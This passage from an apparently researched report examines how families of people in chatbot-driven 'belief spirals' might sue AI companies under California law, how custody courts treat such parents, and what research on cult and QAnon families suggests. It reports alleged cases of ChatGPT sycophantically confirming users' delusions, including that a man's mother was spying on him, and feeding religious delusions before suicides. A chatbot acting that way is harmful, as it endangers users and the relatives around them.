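A non-user can sue the user, for example for assault or defamation. This is legally simpler than suing a company, but someone who has lost his job or is in hospital may have no money to pay damages. A person who never opened an OpenAI account has one advantage over users when suing the company, because they never agreed to its terms of use, which include an arbitration clause and limits on its liability.

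Adams's estate, Doe and Gates all filed in California, so the table shows roughly how California law would treat three people. The third person is an invented but typical example, a woman who was not physically injured but whose marriage ended after her husband's belief spiral.

| Claim against the company | Adams's estate | Jane Doe | Divorced spouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful death | Available | Not available | Not available |
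| Product liability | Good fit | Doubtful without a physical injury | Very weak |
| Negligence | Possible, if OpenAI helped create the danger | Good fit, because of the alleged warnings | Weak |
| Loss of companionship | Not available | Not available | Possible, but hard to prove |

### Wrongful death

A wrongful death claim compensates close relatives for their losses when someone's wrongdoing causes a death. The estate can also bring a survival claim, which covers what the dead person could have sued for. Both require proof of an underlying wrong, such as negligence or a defective product.

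Adams's estate brings both claims, and a spouse can do the same if the user dies. The widow of 48-year-old Joe Ceccanti brought one of the coordinated cases. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, ChatGPT convinced him that he had broken mathematics and physics. His wife urged him to stop using it, and when he tried, he had a breakdown in which he could not recognise her or himself. He died by suicide after two rounds of crisis care. Several details match those of a husband in Futurism's June 2025 report who was committed to hospital, so the press accounts and court filings may describe the same family.

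Doe is alive, so this claim doesn't apply to her. California gives it to the surviving spouse and children, so a divorced wife normally can't sue if her former husband dies, though her children could.

### Product liability for bystanders

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful. Bystanders can claim as well as customers. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car with an allegedly defective drive shaft swerved into another vehicle, and the California Supreme Court held that the people in the other vehicle could sue the manufacturer. It reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, because a buyer can inspect the product or choose a different one. Adams's lawyers make nearly the same argument when they write that she could not protect herself "from a danger she could not see".

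A court must first decide whether a chatbot is a product. In pending cases, companies have argued that chatbot output is protected speech, to which product liability law doesn't apply. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product claims against the companion app Character.AI go ahead (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). The judge was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. This early decision by one trial judge does not bind the courts in California.

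The plaintiff must then prove a defect. Under one California test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Soelberg's estate argues that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to confirm a user's delusion that his own relatives are a threat. It also alleges that the chatbot was defective because it lacked any safeguard that ends a conversation when identified third parties are at risk. A second test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits and with safer alternatives. Under that test, the plaintiffs could point to later models that OpenAI says are less sycophantic.

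A failure-to-warn claim suits bystanders less well. If ChatGPT had displayed a notice that it can reinforce delusions, Soelberg would probably have dismissed it, and his mother would never have seen it.

Product liability mainly covers death, physical injury and damage to property. Doe's main losses are fear, humiliation and damage to her reputation, so her design claim is less certain than the Adams claim. The divorced wife's losses are emotional and financial, and a court would probably reject a product claim for them.

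### Negligence and the duty to protect

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and harmed her by breaking it. People generally have no duty to control someone else or to warn his possible victims. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a psychologist at a university clinic that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. California later narrowed the duty to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable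 victim.

Adams was identifiable, but the public chats contain no threat against her. Under the narrowed rule, even a human therapist might not have been liable on that evidence. Doe's allegations come much closer to establishing liability. OpenAI's staff had allegedly seen chats that named targets, and she had written to the company.

OpenAI is not a therapist, however, so a court would have to extend *Tarasoff* to cover it. One argument for doing so is that some users treat ChatGPT as a therapist, and the company can read what they write. On the other hand, a therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients and knows them personally, while ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. A system that flagged only one in 100,000 of them each week would leave OpenAI's staff with 12,000 people to assess. Many would be novelists or people venting about a relative, and warning the relative could itself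 do harm.

Two lawsuits over mass shootings will test this duty. In one, families claim that OpenAI was negligent because it did not report a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after flagging her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). In the Florida State case, the widow of one victim argues that ChatGPT should have had a way to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A ruling for the Tumbler Ridge families would help Doe more than Adams, because it would depend on what the company's staff had already seen. It would also rest on different facts, so a California court could decline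 to follow it.

Another argument for Adams's estate is that OpenAI's product helped create the danger, so the company did more than fail to rescue her. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road, and the driver died. The California Supreme Court held the station liable, although the station had only broadcast words and the teenagers had done the driving. By contrast, a California appeals court ruled in *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981) that NBC was not liable when children copied an assault from a film, because the network had not incited the assault.

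The Adams case falls somewhere between the film and radio cases. ChatGPT's messages were far more targeted than a film, since they addressed one man about his own mother over months. But the radio station urged its listeners to do the dangerous thing, while ChatGPT does not urge Soelberg to attack his mother in any message that is public.

California's courts have also considered harm that a person carries home to his family. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), the state's Supreme Court held that companies using asbestos owed a duty to people who lived with their workers, because fibres travelled home on clothing. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the same court refused to impose a similar duty on an employer whose worker gave his wife COVID-19, partly because the number of possible claims would be enormous. Lawyers for relatives will want judges to compare belief spirals to asbestos,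 on the grounds that the hazard is known and the victims are a limited group living in the same house. Chatbot companies will prefer the comparison with COVID-19, since almost every family now includes someone who uses a chatbot.

The divorced wife has the weakest claim under any of these precedents. Someone who suffers distress from a relative's injury can usually recover damages only if she was present and knew it was happening. A wife who watches her husband change over three months has no single event to point to. Courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases.

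### A spouse's claim for loss of companionship

The divorced wife's loss best fits a claim called loss of consortium, which compensates a spouse for lost affection, company, sexual relations and help at home when somebody wrongfully injures the other spouse. California has recognised the claim since *Rodriguez v. Bethlehem Steel* (1974), and in *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980) the court accepted that the injury to the other spouse can be psychological. A wife could therefore argue that a chatbot made her husband psychotic and deprived her of her marriage.

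She would first have to prove that the company wronged him, and his testimony may hurt her case. If he still thinks he has made a great discovery, he will deny that he was injured and may refuse to share his chat logs. If he has no diagnosis, she may be unable to show a recognised injury. A court would also normally award damages only for what she lost during the marriage, not after the divorce.

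Doe can't make this claim because she and her former boyfriend were not married. Adams's estate can't make it either, because California doesn't extend it to parents and children. For the same reason, a child whose father is alive but delusional can't sue for the loss of his companionship.

A few states still let people sue an outsider for destroying their marriage, under a claim called alienation of affection. California abolished the claim in 1939. North Carolina, where Gates lives, still allows it, but only against a natural person, which rules out using it against OpenAI.

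### Prior illness and the user's own act

Companies can argue that the user was already ill. In injury cases, though, a vulnerable victim can usually recover damages even if a less vulnerable one would have been unharmed. That rule helps Soelberg's estate more than his mother's. Her estate must prove that the chatbot was a substantial factor in his killing her, and his long decline before he used ChatGPT gives OpenAI an alternative explanation. Psychiatric research can't show which explanation is right in his case.

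Companies also argue that they are not directly responsible for crimes their users commit. A deliberate crime by someone else can break the chain of causation, though usually not if the crime was foreseeable. Most people with psychosis are never violent, which makes a killing hard to foresee in any one conversation. But a company with hundreds of millions of users could expect some of them to be violent towards a relative. A court may reach a different conclusion about foreseeability depending on whether it considers the individual user or all users.

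Even if Adams's estate wins, the share of fault assigned to her son, Soelberg, could greatly reduce what it receives. In California, each defendant pays for non-economic losses, such as a family's loss of love and company, only in proportion to its own fault. If a jury put those losses at $10 million and assigned 80% of the fault to Soelberg and 20% to OpenAI, OpenAI would pay $2 million. It could still have to pay all of the economic losses, such as lost income, but these tend to be small when the victim is 83.

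Another defence, that the chatbot only repeated public information, fits belief spirals poorly. In the Florida State case, OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers "that could be found broadly across public sources" (Fortune, 2026). A statement that a man's mother is spying on him through a printer can't be found in public sources, so the company would have to defend it as an opinion, a story the user asked for, or a mistake.

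### Whether chatbot laws let non-users sue

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A parent or spouse who never used the chatbot could therefore try to sue. But the law mostly requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI, respond to suicidal thoughts and protect minors. It does not require them to avoid reinforcing a delusion or to protect someone a user has threatened. The parents of a suicidal teenager might be able to show a violation. Doe probably could not, and Adams died before the law took effect.

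New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires regular reminders that the companion is not human and a plan for responding to suicidal thoughts. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so relatives cannot sue under it.

A second California law, AB 316, helps plaintiffs less. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, deny that the harm was foreseeable and blame other people, which are the defences that matter most in these cases.

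States can sue even when relatives can't. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in its consumer protection complaint against OpenAI that ChatGPT has "aided and abetted" mass shooters. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed suits on 14 October 2026. Such cases can lead to fines or changes to the product, but they don't usually compensate individual families.

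For people in Doe's position, a change to the product may help more than damages. She wants the court to stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style psychological analyses of identifiable people. That order would have blocked the reports about her, and a similar rule for Claude would have prevented many of its judgments that a user's spouse was a narcissist. Without a careful exception, it could also stop a chatbot from telling a frightened woman whether her partner's behaviour fits a pattern of abuse, because she might describe him in much the same words that Doe's former boyfriend used about Doe.

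## Children of users in a belief spiral

A child can't move out when a parent enters a belief spiral, and usually can't call a doctor or a lawyer either. Yet there is less evidence about users' children than about their spouses. Relatives who answered the Human Line Project's survey reported five losses of custody. Almost all the other evidence comes from a few sentences in stories about marriages.

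### Children in the published cases

A ten-year-old boy overheard his parents arguing and asked them not to divorce. His father told the Futurism reporter Maggie Harrison Dupré that his wife's "immediate reaction" was to ask ChatGPT to respond. Nobody has published the reply, which may have been kind, and it isn't clear whether the boy knew that his mother hadn't written it.

Two preschool children in a car heard the chatbot. Their mother, who was in the passenger seat, said this happened regularly. When she said she didn't want to argue in front of the children, or needed to go to bed, her spouse would turn on ChatGPT and ask it, "can you believe what she's doing?" A recording confirms at least one such incident.

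Neither story clearly involves a delusion, so the closest research is on quarrelling parents. *Interparental Conflict and Youth Problem Behaviors* (Buehler, Anthony and colleagues, 1997) combined 68 studies and found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations. At that size, a child from a high-conflict home would have more behaviour problems than a child from a low-conflict home about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if conflict and behaviour problems were unrelated. The studies can't show how much of this difference the conflict caused, and none involved a chatbot.

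There is even less information about the children in other cases involving delusions. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues summarise the story of "Allyson", a 29-year-old mother of two who asked ChatGPT for marriage advice and came to believe in interdimensional "Guardians". The New York Times reported in June 2025 that she attacked her husband after he questioned her chatbot use and the damage it was doing to the family. Daily Pioneer reported that the wife in the North Carolina poisoning lawsuit allegedly feared for her children's future and her own.

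Some children have lost a parent. Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old accountant in Alabama, died by suicide in June 2025. Advance Local's *ChatGPT convinced an Alabama woman to end her life* describes her as a mother. Her family is suing OpenAI and alleges that ChatGPT fed her religious delusions, according to Harrison Dupré's *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (2026). She had started using ChatGPT six months before her death, for emails and expenses.

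Accounts from users' adult children are rare. One comes from Erik Soelberg, whose father killed his grandmother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He has said publicly that ChatGPT cut his father off from the real world. His father's estate is suing OpenAI, so he is not a neutral witness, but he knew his father long before his father started using ChatGPT.

None of the published cases includes an official finding that a user neglected a child. The nearest evidence is milder, such as Kay Tanner's complaint that she couldn't get her husband's attention at bedtime. There is also no documented case of a child adopting a parent's chatbot-reinforced belief. It could happen, since children trust their parents and young children have few ways to check what their parents tell them. In the research on folie à famille, the son in the isolated family of three came to share his father's delusion. A child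 who still sees a sceptical parent, a teacher and friends is much better protected.

### How a family court decides

Family courts are not supposed to take children away from a parent to punish strange beliefs. In England the child's welfare comes first. In *M v F*, a Family Court case about controlling and coercive behaviour, the judge wrote that the court "has no business in punishing the conduct of either parent". American courts ask what arrangement is in the child's best interests. Under the Uniform Marriage and Divorce Act, a model for several states' laws, judges must ignore a parent's conduct if it "does not affect his relationship to the child".

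A judge therefore has to find out what the parent did and what it meant for the child. A father who thinks he has overturned physics may keep his children if he still makes breakfast and gets everyone to school, but one who thinks the school is poisoning his daughter may lose custody, because he could stop her from eating or keep her at home.

Delusions that involve the child are the most worrying. In 2009 the National Patient Safety Agency told mental health staff in England and Wales to refer a family to children's services if a patient had delusional beliefs about their child. This standard would have required a referral for the man who spent ten days convinced that only he could save his wife and children, even though he meant to protect them.

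Courts can stop short of removing children, for example by ordering supervised visits or requiring the parent to get treatment. But a custody case can easily outlast the parent's symptoms, which lasted a median of four months in the Human Line reports. A temporary order made when symptoms were at their worst could still be in force after the parent has recovered, and by then the children may have settled into a new home.

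No published ruling appears to have decided custody because of a belief spiral. The closest is an Indian case from October 2026. LiveLaw's *In Custody Case Before Gujarat High Court Mother Alleges Father's Excessive ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the court refused to interfere with a mother's custody of her daughter. The mother had alleged that her husband's extensive reliance on ChatGPT contributed to their marital problems, but the court did not make that finding. Relying too much on a chatbot is also different from holding a false belief.

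An English case shows how a court can assess a parent who raises concerns before it decides. In *BCP v a mother and others* (Howard, 2026), four children aged two to nine were living with their mother in a residential assessment unit, where staff can watch how a parent copes. Family Law Week's *Re A, B, C, D* (2026) reports that she had a personality disorder and had allegedly made repeated, unsubstantiated claims that other people had abused the children. The AI "hallucinations" mentioned in the case title are errors by an AI system, not the mother's symptoms, and nothing suggests that a chatbot contributed to her beliefs.

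Courts have more experience with parents in high-control groups. In 1995 an English judge, Lord Justice Ward, had to decide whether a small boy could stay with his mother in The Family, formerly the Children of God, when his grandmother wanted him out. Ward found that the group had a history of sexually abusing children, but he let the boy stay with his mother after the group renounced some of its founder's teachings and accepted conditions. He focused on the risk to this boy and did not treat the mother's faith as decisive.

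### Chat logs as evidence

Parents have begun to use each other's chatbot conversations in court. Pink Tape's *Chat GPT prompts* (2025), a post on an English family law blog, discusses a case in which one party apparently took screenshots of another's prompts without their knowledge. Prompts could be important evidence in some cases. For example, if a carer asked about a particular type of injury before anyone had diagnosed it in the child, the question could reveal what the carer knew. In the case the post discusses, the prompts had several possible explanations.

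In a belief-spiral case, a judge should treat a mother's messages to the chatbot as evidence of what she feared, how long she was awake and whether she planned to act. The chatbot's replies prove nothing about the father, though they may help explain why she stopped letting him see the children.

Selective screenshots are another risk. A parent who wrote "I think he's trying to kill us" at 3 a.m. may have written "I know that's silly" five minutes later, and an opponent could copy only the first message. A full export with dates would be much fairer, but it would also give a hostile former partner months of the parent's private thoughts.

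Text that a parent wrote with a chatbot's help is also hard to assess. In *AI in the family courts*, julia507 describes a 2026 hearing in which lawyers questioned a witness at length about an AI-assisted statement, and the judge reportedly still wasn't clear how the witness had produced it. If a parent uses a chatbot to write up a child's account, the judge may be unable to tell which words were the child's.

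### "AI psychosis" as an accusation

A parent in a custody dispute gains an advantage if the court believes the other parent has "AI psychosis". No agreed test can confirm or rule it out, and the accused parent's denial may not help, because a lawyer can present it as a sign that the parent doesn't recognize their own illness.

The accusation could be especially unfair to a parent who used a chatbot because they were frightened or couldn't afford a lawyer. Long conversations about an abusive husband can look obsessive to someone who doesn't know what he did. According to julia507, the Court of Appeal in England found it "entirely understandable" that a mother without a lawyer had relied on AI-generated legal argument.

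Family courts have already faced a similar dispute over "parental alienation syndrome", the supposed condition of a child whom one parent has turned against the other. This Girl Strong's *The Alienation Trap* (2025), a personal blog post, cites 2024 guidance from the Family Justice Council, which advises on family justice in England and Wales. The guidance reportedly rejects the syndrome as having no evidential basis, but accepts that proven alienating behaviour can harm children. It also warns that a child's refusal to see a parent is not proof of manipulation, because the child may have a good reason.

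The same approach would work in cases involving chatbots. A lawyer who wants to restrict a father's contact should have to show that he missed school pickups, stopped his medication or told the children that their mother was a spy. The court could act on any of these without deciding whether he has "AI psychosis". If the children say they are scared of him, the court should ask them why before assuming that their mother taught them to say it.

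### Children of parents with psychosis

Research on parental psychosis can suggest what to look for in these families. Much of it uses national registers, which cover whole populations and so avoid the main weakness of press accounts. But the parents in these studies are often ill for years, and they affect their children through their genes as well as through the home they create.

Some of the strongest evidence is on injury. *Association between maternal and paternal mental illness and risk of injuries in children and adolescents* (Nevriana, Pierce and colleagues, 2020) followed about 1.5 million children in Sweden. In the first year or so of life, children with a mentally ill parent had about two more injuries a year per 100 children than other children did (about 2,088 per 100,000 person-years). After adjustment for differences between the families, their injury rate was 30% higher. For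 injuries from violence, which were much rarer, the rate was about three and a half times as high. The increase was slightly larger for common parental disorders, such as depression and anxiety, than for psychosis.

Differences in mental health also appear early. The Danish High Risk and Resilience Study assessed 522 seven-year-olds and found that 38.7% of those with a parent with schizophrenia had already met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. The figure was 35.6% for children of parents with bipolar disorder and 15.2% for the comparison group. A meta-analysis of 33 studies by Rasic, Hajek and colleagues (2014) found that about a third of the children of parents with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression develop one of these illnesses by adulthood, around 2.5 times the rate in other families.

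Genes probably explain much of that difference, and adoption studies help separate their effects from those of upbringing. Tienari, Wynne and colleagues (2004) followed Finnish adoptees, some of whose biological mothers had a schizophrenia-related disorder. Of these high-risk adoptees, 36.8% developed such a disorder if raised in troubled families, compared with 5.8% if raised in healthier ones. Among adoptees without the inherited risk, the figure was about 5% in both kinds of family. This suggests that a troubled home matters most for children who are already vulnerable, although a child's early symptoms can also cause trouble at home.

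Ranning, Laursen and colleagues (2018) found in Danish registers that children of parents with schizophrenia had lower school grades, while children of parents with bipolar disorder had little or no deficit. Inherited learning difficulties may account for some of the difference.

Poverty complicates all of these comparisons. Severe mental illness is more common among poor families, so researchers often adjust for income. But illness can also cause poverty, so adjusting for income can remove some of the harm they are trying to measure. This matters for belief spirals because a parent in one may lose a good job within months.

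Registers can't record what a child does at home. For *Children Caring for Parents with Mental Illness* (2003), Aldridge and Becker interviewed children, parents and professionals connected with 40 families. Children did housework, watched for changes in their parent's mood and tried to keep the parent safe. Some felt closer to their parent as a result. The study only included families where a child was already a carer, so it can't show how common such care is.

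### Children raised in high-control groups

Studies of high-control groups are smaller, and most rely on adults' memories. Lalich and McLaren interviewed 65 people who had grown up in 39 groups for *Escaping Utopia* (2017). Many described little outside contact, patchy schooling, and adults who taught them to fear outsiders. Leaving often meant losing their parents and siblings, and some did not know how to rent a flat or open a bank account. People who left and were unhappy about their childhood are probably more likely to volunteer for such a study than people who stayed.

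Researchers who visit a group can get a very different result. In the early 1990s, Lawrence Lilliston and Gary Shepherd assessed about 30 children living in The Family's homes and found them generally well adjusted. The group had agreed to the visits and could influence what the researchers saw, so their finding is weak evidence too.

A population survey avoids both problems but can cover only larger and milder groups. *High-Cost Religion, Religious Switching, and Health* (Scheitle and Adamczyk, 2010) used the US General Social Survey to study people raised in strict denominations such as Jehovah's Witnesses. About 40% of those who stayed reported excellent health, compared with about 25% of those who had switched to another religion. Losing friends and family may have damaged the leavers' health, or poor health may have made people more likely to leave.

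### Months or years

The finding about injuries is the most likely to apply to a short spiral. A toddler can get hurt within a few minutes of being left unsupervised, and a parent who has hardly slept for a week can't supervise well. Parents can also start fighting right away, and a child can start looking after a parent right away if that parent stops cooking or starts talking about suicide. For a one-year-old, a four-month spiral lasts a third of their life.

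A short spiral can still have permanent results. A parent's death or a divorce affects a child for years after the conversations end, and a family that loses its home doesn't get it back when the parent recovers a few months later.

The higher rates of adult mental illness are a poor guide to the effects of a few months of exposure. A child whose parent has a single episode brought on by drugs and lost sleep probably faces a much lower risk than a child whose parent has schizophrenia. However, some spirals turn out to be the first episode of bipolar disorder. Children in those families have an inherited risk regardless of what the chatbot did, and may live through more of the parent's episodes.

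Most of the damage from high-control groups also depends on years of isolation. A user's child normally still goes to school, and no group stops the other parent from disagreeing. But within weeks, a parent could divide the family into believers and enemies, as these groups do, and a child who wants to keep both parents would then have to pretend to one of them. The comparison is closer if a single parent in a long spiral homeschools the children.

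### What nobody has asked the children

No published study of belief spirals has interviewed users' children. Researchers don't know whether the children noticed a change before the adults did, who looked after them, or whether they told a teacher. No one has asked whether a parent had them talk to the chatbot, whether they thought it was alive, or what would have helped.

Such interviews would be difficult to arrange during a custody dispute, because either parent could refuse consent or try to use the answers in court. Researchers could start with older children. Someone who was 17 when a parent's spiral began in the spring of 2025 is now an adult and can agree to an interview without either parent's consent.

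## Families of cult members and conspiracy believers

Researchers have asked relatives of cult members about their own lives since at least 1979, and relatives of conspiracy believers since about 2020. This research covers much that studies of chatbot users leave out, such as guilt, shame and the decision to cut off contact. The findings apply to belief spirals only if a chatbot affects a family much as a high-control group or a conspiracy movement does.

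### What relatives of cult members report

The best-known books for families came from people who had counselled relatives or had left a group themselves. Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist, wrote *Cults in Our Midst* (1995) with the sociologist Janja Lalich, a former member of a political cult. Steven Hassan, who had belonged to the Unification Church, wrote *Combating Cult Mind Control* (1988). Both books describe people who grow distant from their families and give their money or labour to a group. Relatives often don't understand at first how such groups work and explain the change as a phase or stress.

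Parents then look for what they did wrong. In a review of this literature, Almendros, González-Espejito and colleagues (2025) cite Hassan's finding that guilt is especially common and paralysing. A group can make the guilt worse by presenting ordinary mistakes as cruelty. One family told their therapists that their son, who was in a therapy cult, had "discovered" under hypnosis that his mother and older sister had sexually abused him. They denied it, and he cut off contact. As with the spouses whom chatbot users accused of abuse, an outsider can't tell from the denial alone who is right.

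In a 1980 survey, 105 relatives, mostly parents, answered questions about a family member in a new religious group. Fifty-seven said involvement had very much separated the person from the family, and 55 said it had led to financial exploitation. But 30 also saw some benefit, such as a calmer mood or less trouble with drugs and alcohol. Most of the 105 relatives had written in for help after reading about cults in a newspaper advice column, so the survey missed families who weren't worried.

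*Cult Conversion From the Perspective of Families* (Castaño, Bélanger and Moyano, 2022) collected data from 100 relatives in 15 countries. The relatives often reported anxiety, depression, fear and family breakdown, and many had found little legal or psychological help.

Almendros and colleagues surveyed 264 relatives and friends of people in abusive groups or relationships. They measured distress with standard questionnaires, including some that researchers use with carers of people with schizophrenia. Those who neglected their own needs because of the person tended to be more anxious (a correlation of 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Anxiety was almost as closely linked to stigma, which included finding the situation hard to explain and feeling that health professionals did not take it seriously (0.52).

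The survey also bears on how families should respond. Relatives who criticised the person more were more likely to say that the situation was breaking up the family (0.42), while worrying about the person was only weakly linked to breakup (0.10). This doesn't prove that criticism breaks up families, because criticism was even more closely linked to how badly the person behaved (0.75), and bad behaviour could cause both the criticism and the breakup.

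These results have two large limitations. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more distressed these relatives were than other people. And 53% of the relatives had once belonged to the same group or relationship, so some of their distress may come from their own time in it, a source of distress that very few relatives of chatbot users share.

### Grief for someone who is still alive

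Pauline Boss, an American family therapist, developed the idea of "ambiguous loss" in the 1970s while studying the families of pilots missing in Southeast Asia. Her book *Ambiguous Loss* (1999) describes two kinds. In one, a person is physically gone but the family can't stop expecting them back, as with a missing soldier. In the other, the person is physically present but seems psychologically gone, as in dementia. Neither kind comes with a funeral or an agreed date of the loss. Relatives can also disagree about whether a loss has happened. A brother who has started to grieve may look disloyal to a mother who is sure that her son will recover.

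When a daughter moves to a commune and stops writing, her family loses contact with her, much as a missing soldier's family does. A husband who sits at the kitchen table talking to a chatbot is still at home, so his family's loss is closer to that of a dementia patient's family. *You lose the person; they're still there but you don't recognize them* (Kamitz, Green and colleagues, 2025), whose title comes from an interview, reports this second kind of loss among partners of conspiracy believers and calls it the "psychosocial death" of the partner. It also reports that other people often failed to recognise the grief. One woman compared her situation with that of her husband's sister, who was addicted to opioids, and said, "With addiction, at least people feel sorry for you."

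Nobody has measured ambiguous loss among relatives of chatbot users, though the idea fits Dex, the support-group moderator who hoped to reconnect with his wife but then gave up. Dementia is an imperfect comparison because people can recover from a belief spiral. A wife may finish grieving for her marriage and then find that her husband has recovered and expects to resume it.

### Relatives of conspiracy believers

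QAnon is a conspiracy movement that began in 2017 with anonymous online posts signed "Q". Its followers believe that Donald Trump is fighting a cabal of Satan-worshipping child abusers. Most followers live at home and follow the movement online, so their families resemble chatbot users' families more closely than commune members' families do.

Kamitz and colleagues interviewed 17 current or former partners of people who believed in conspiracy theories. Thirteen of the relationships had ended, and 11 of those interviewees blamed the theories directly. Most had started by arguing with facts, found this made the conflict worse, and then tried to avoid the subject. Avoidance sometimes brought a few peaceful weeks, but it was hard to keep up because the partner could connect almost anything to a conspiracy. Some interviewees drank more or couldn't sleep. Others began to doubt their own sanity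 because their partner seemed so certain. Several stayed because they thought the partner might be ill and felt a duty to help, and one couldn't leave because her immigration status depended on the relationship. Many who did leave felt relieved.

Eleven of the 17 interviewees came from r/QAnonCasualties, a subreddit where relatives and friends of believers look for support, so couples who coped well are probably missing. The interviews show how this kind of harm unfolds, but not how often conspiracy beliefs end relationships.

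St-Amant, King and colleagues ran a larger survey for *Qollateral* (2023), questioning 473 relatives and friends of QAnon believers in May and June 2021. Among parents, children and siblings, 76% said that the believer's involvement had harmed their own mental health, compared with about half of extended relatives and other contacts. Immediate relatives who lived with the believer were about 21 percentage points more likely to report such harm than those who lived elsewhere. Respondents younger than the believer also reported it more often, perhaps because some depended on that person. The survey grouped romantic partners with friends and co-workers, so it reveals little about spouses.

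St-Amant and colleagues also describe an internet survey by Moskalenko and colleagues that, unlike most of this research, had a comparison group. People with a QAnon believer among their relatives or friends reported more anxiety and post-traumatic stress than people without one. But the sample was far from typical. Of the 288 participants, 80% said they knew a believer, compared with one in five Americans in 2022, according to PsyPost.

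Posts on r/QAnonCasualties cover more cases in less detail. Haupt, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Online Social Support for Countering QAnon Conspiracies*, read the 418 posts that drew the most votes and comments in the year from July 2021. The believer was a parent in 40% of the posts and a partner in 16.3%. More than a third of the writers described pressure to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine or to use unproven treatments. Contact had ended in 68 cases. Usually the writer had ended it (40 cases), but in 19 cases the believer had, and in 9 the decision was mutual.

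Only 20 of the 418 posts (4.8%) mentioned a believer who had given up the beliefs. BuzzFeed News' *We literally watched as she became radicalized* found no such case in nearly 200 readers' accounts. The true recovery rate is probably higher, since people have less reason to write about a relative who has lost interest in QAnon.

*Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (Doan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used software to analyse 12,747 posts from the same forum. A language model judged which emotions each post contained. Writers expressed more anger and disgust when politics or religion seemed to have led the believer to QAnon, and more fear and sadness when the story involved failing health or a personal collapse. The reported effects are small, although the paper calls the type of believer a "powerful" predictor of these emotions. A one-unit shift in the paper's measure changed the odds of an emotion by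 13% at most, which would move a 50% chance by three or four percentage points.

If the pattern holds for families of chatbot users, a wife who thinks her husband is ill may feel mostly fear and sadness, while one who thinks he has chosen a flattering chatbot over her may feel mostly anger. Many relatives can't tell which is true and may go back and forth.

### The dispute over brainwashing

Many scholars of new religious movements think the cult-recovery literature misrepresents the groups and the people who join them. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied the Unification Church for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She found that about 90% of the people who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979 did not join, and that most of those who did join left within about two years. She rejected brainwashing as an explanation because a method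 that could overpower anyone's will should not fail so often.

Barker also warned that accounts from parents and former members are selective. Contented families rarely contact a helpline, and former members may learn from the people who got them out to describe their experience as brainwashing. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left controversial groups voluntarily and reported in 1984 that 9% felt duped or brainwashed, while 67% felt wiser for the experience. These people may have had milder experiences than those whose families intervened. Singer chaired a task force that wrote a report on manipulation in cults. In 1987, a board of the American Psychological Association declined to endorse the report because it found that the work lacked scientific rigour.

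Barker's figures are good evidence against an irresistible technique, but they don't rule out manipulation. Most people ignore fraudulent emails, but those who respond can lose their savings. Researchers who depend on a group's cooperation can also be misled, as may have happened to those who visited The Family's homes. Langone, a psychologist who counselled families, took a middle position. He wrote in Psychiatric Times that cults, like effective sales organisations, adjust their pitch to a person's needs, and that most members are psychologically within the normal range.

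Barker's warning applies equally to the relatives who talked to reporters or filled in the Human Line Project's form. "Brainwashed" is a poor explanation for a husband's beliefs. In the interviews by Kamitz and colleagues, people and their partners used the word about each other. The word can also hide what a husband gets from his conversations with a chatbot. Travis Tanner said his conversations made him a more patient father, and a wife who ignores such a benefit may misjudge why her husband keeps going back.

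Nor does a spiral require brainwashing, since selective agreement misled even the careful reasoner in the model by Chandra and colleagues.

### Forced deprogramming

Some families used force because they believed that cults take away free will. In the early 1970s, Ted Patrick, a Californian whose son had met members of the Children of God, began seizing members of such groups on behalf of their parents. He and his helpers confined the members and argued with them, sometimes for days, until they renounced the group. He called this deprogramming, and others soon offered it for a fee.

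Parents surveyed in 1979 and 1982 described how 49 former members had left their groups. Thirty-one had left after involuntary deprogramming, or after deprogramming under a court order that gave the parents control of their adult child. Only six had left voluntarily. Judging by Barker's findings, these families were unusual, but a parent who knew only families like them could conclude that nobody left without force.

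Some judges granted these orders, called conservatorships, under laws meant mainly for people who could not look after themselves. In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), a California appeals court ruled against the parents of five adult Unification Church members, holding that a court could not take away a believer's freedom unless the believer was gravely disabled. Kidnappings continued despite the ruling. One woman who had spent ten years in the Divine Light Mission, a group led by an Indian guru, sued her parents after three abductions. A Colorado judge ordered them to stop trying to "rescue" her.

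Some families used the same methods against choices that had nothing to do with cults. In 1981, the parents of Stephanie Riethmiller, a young woman in Ohio, paid deprogrammers to seize her because they objected to her relationship with a woman.

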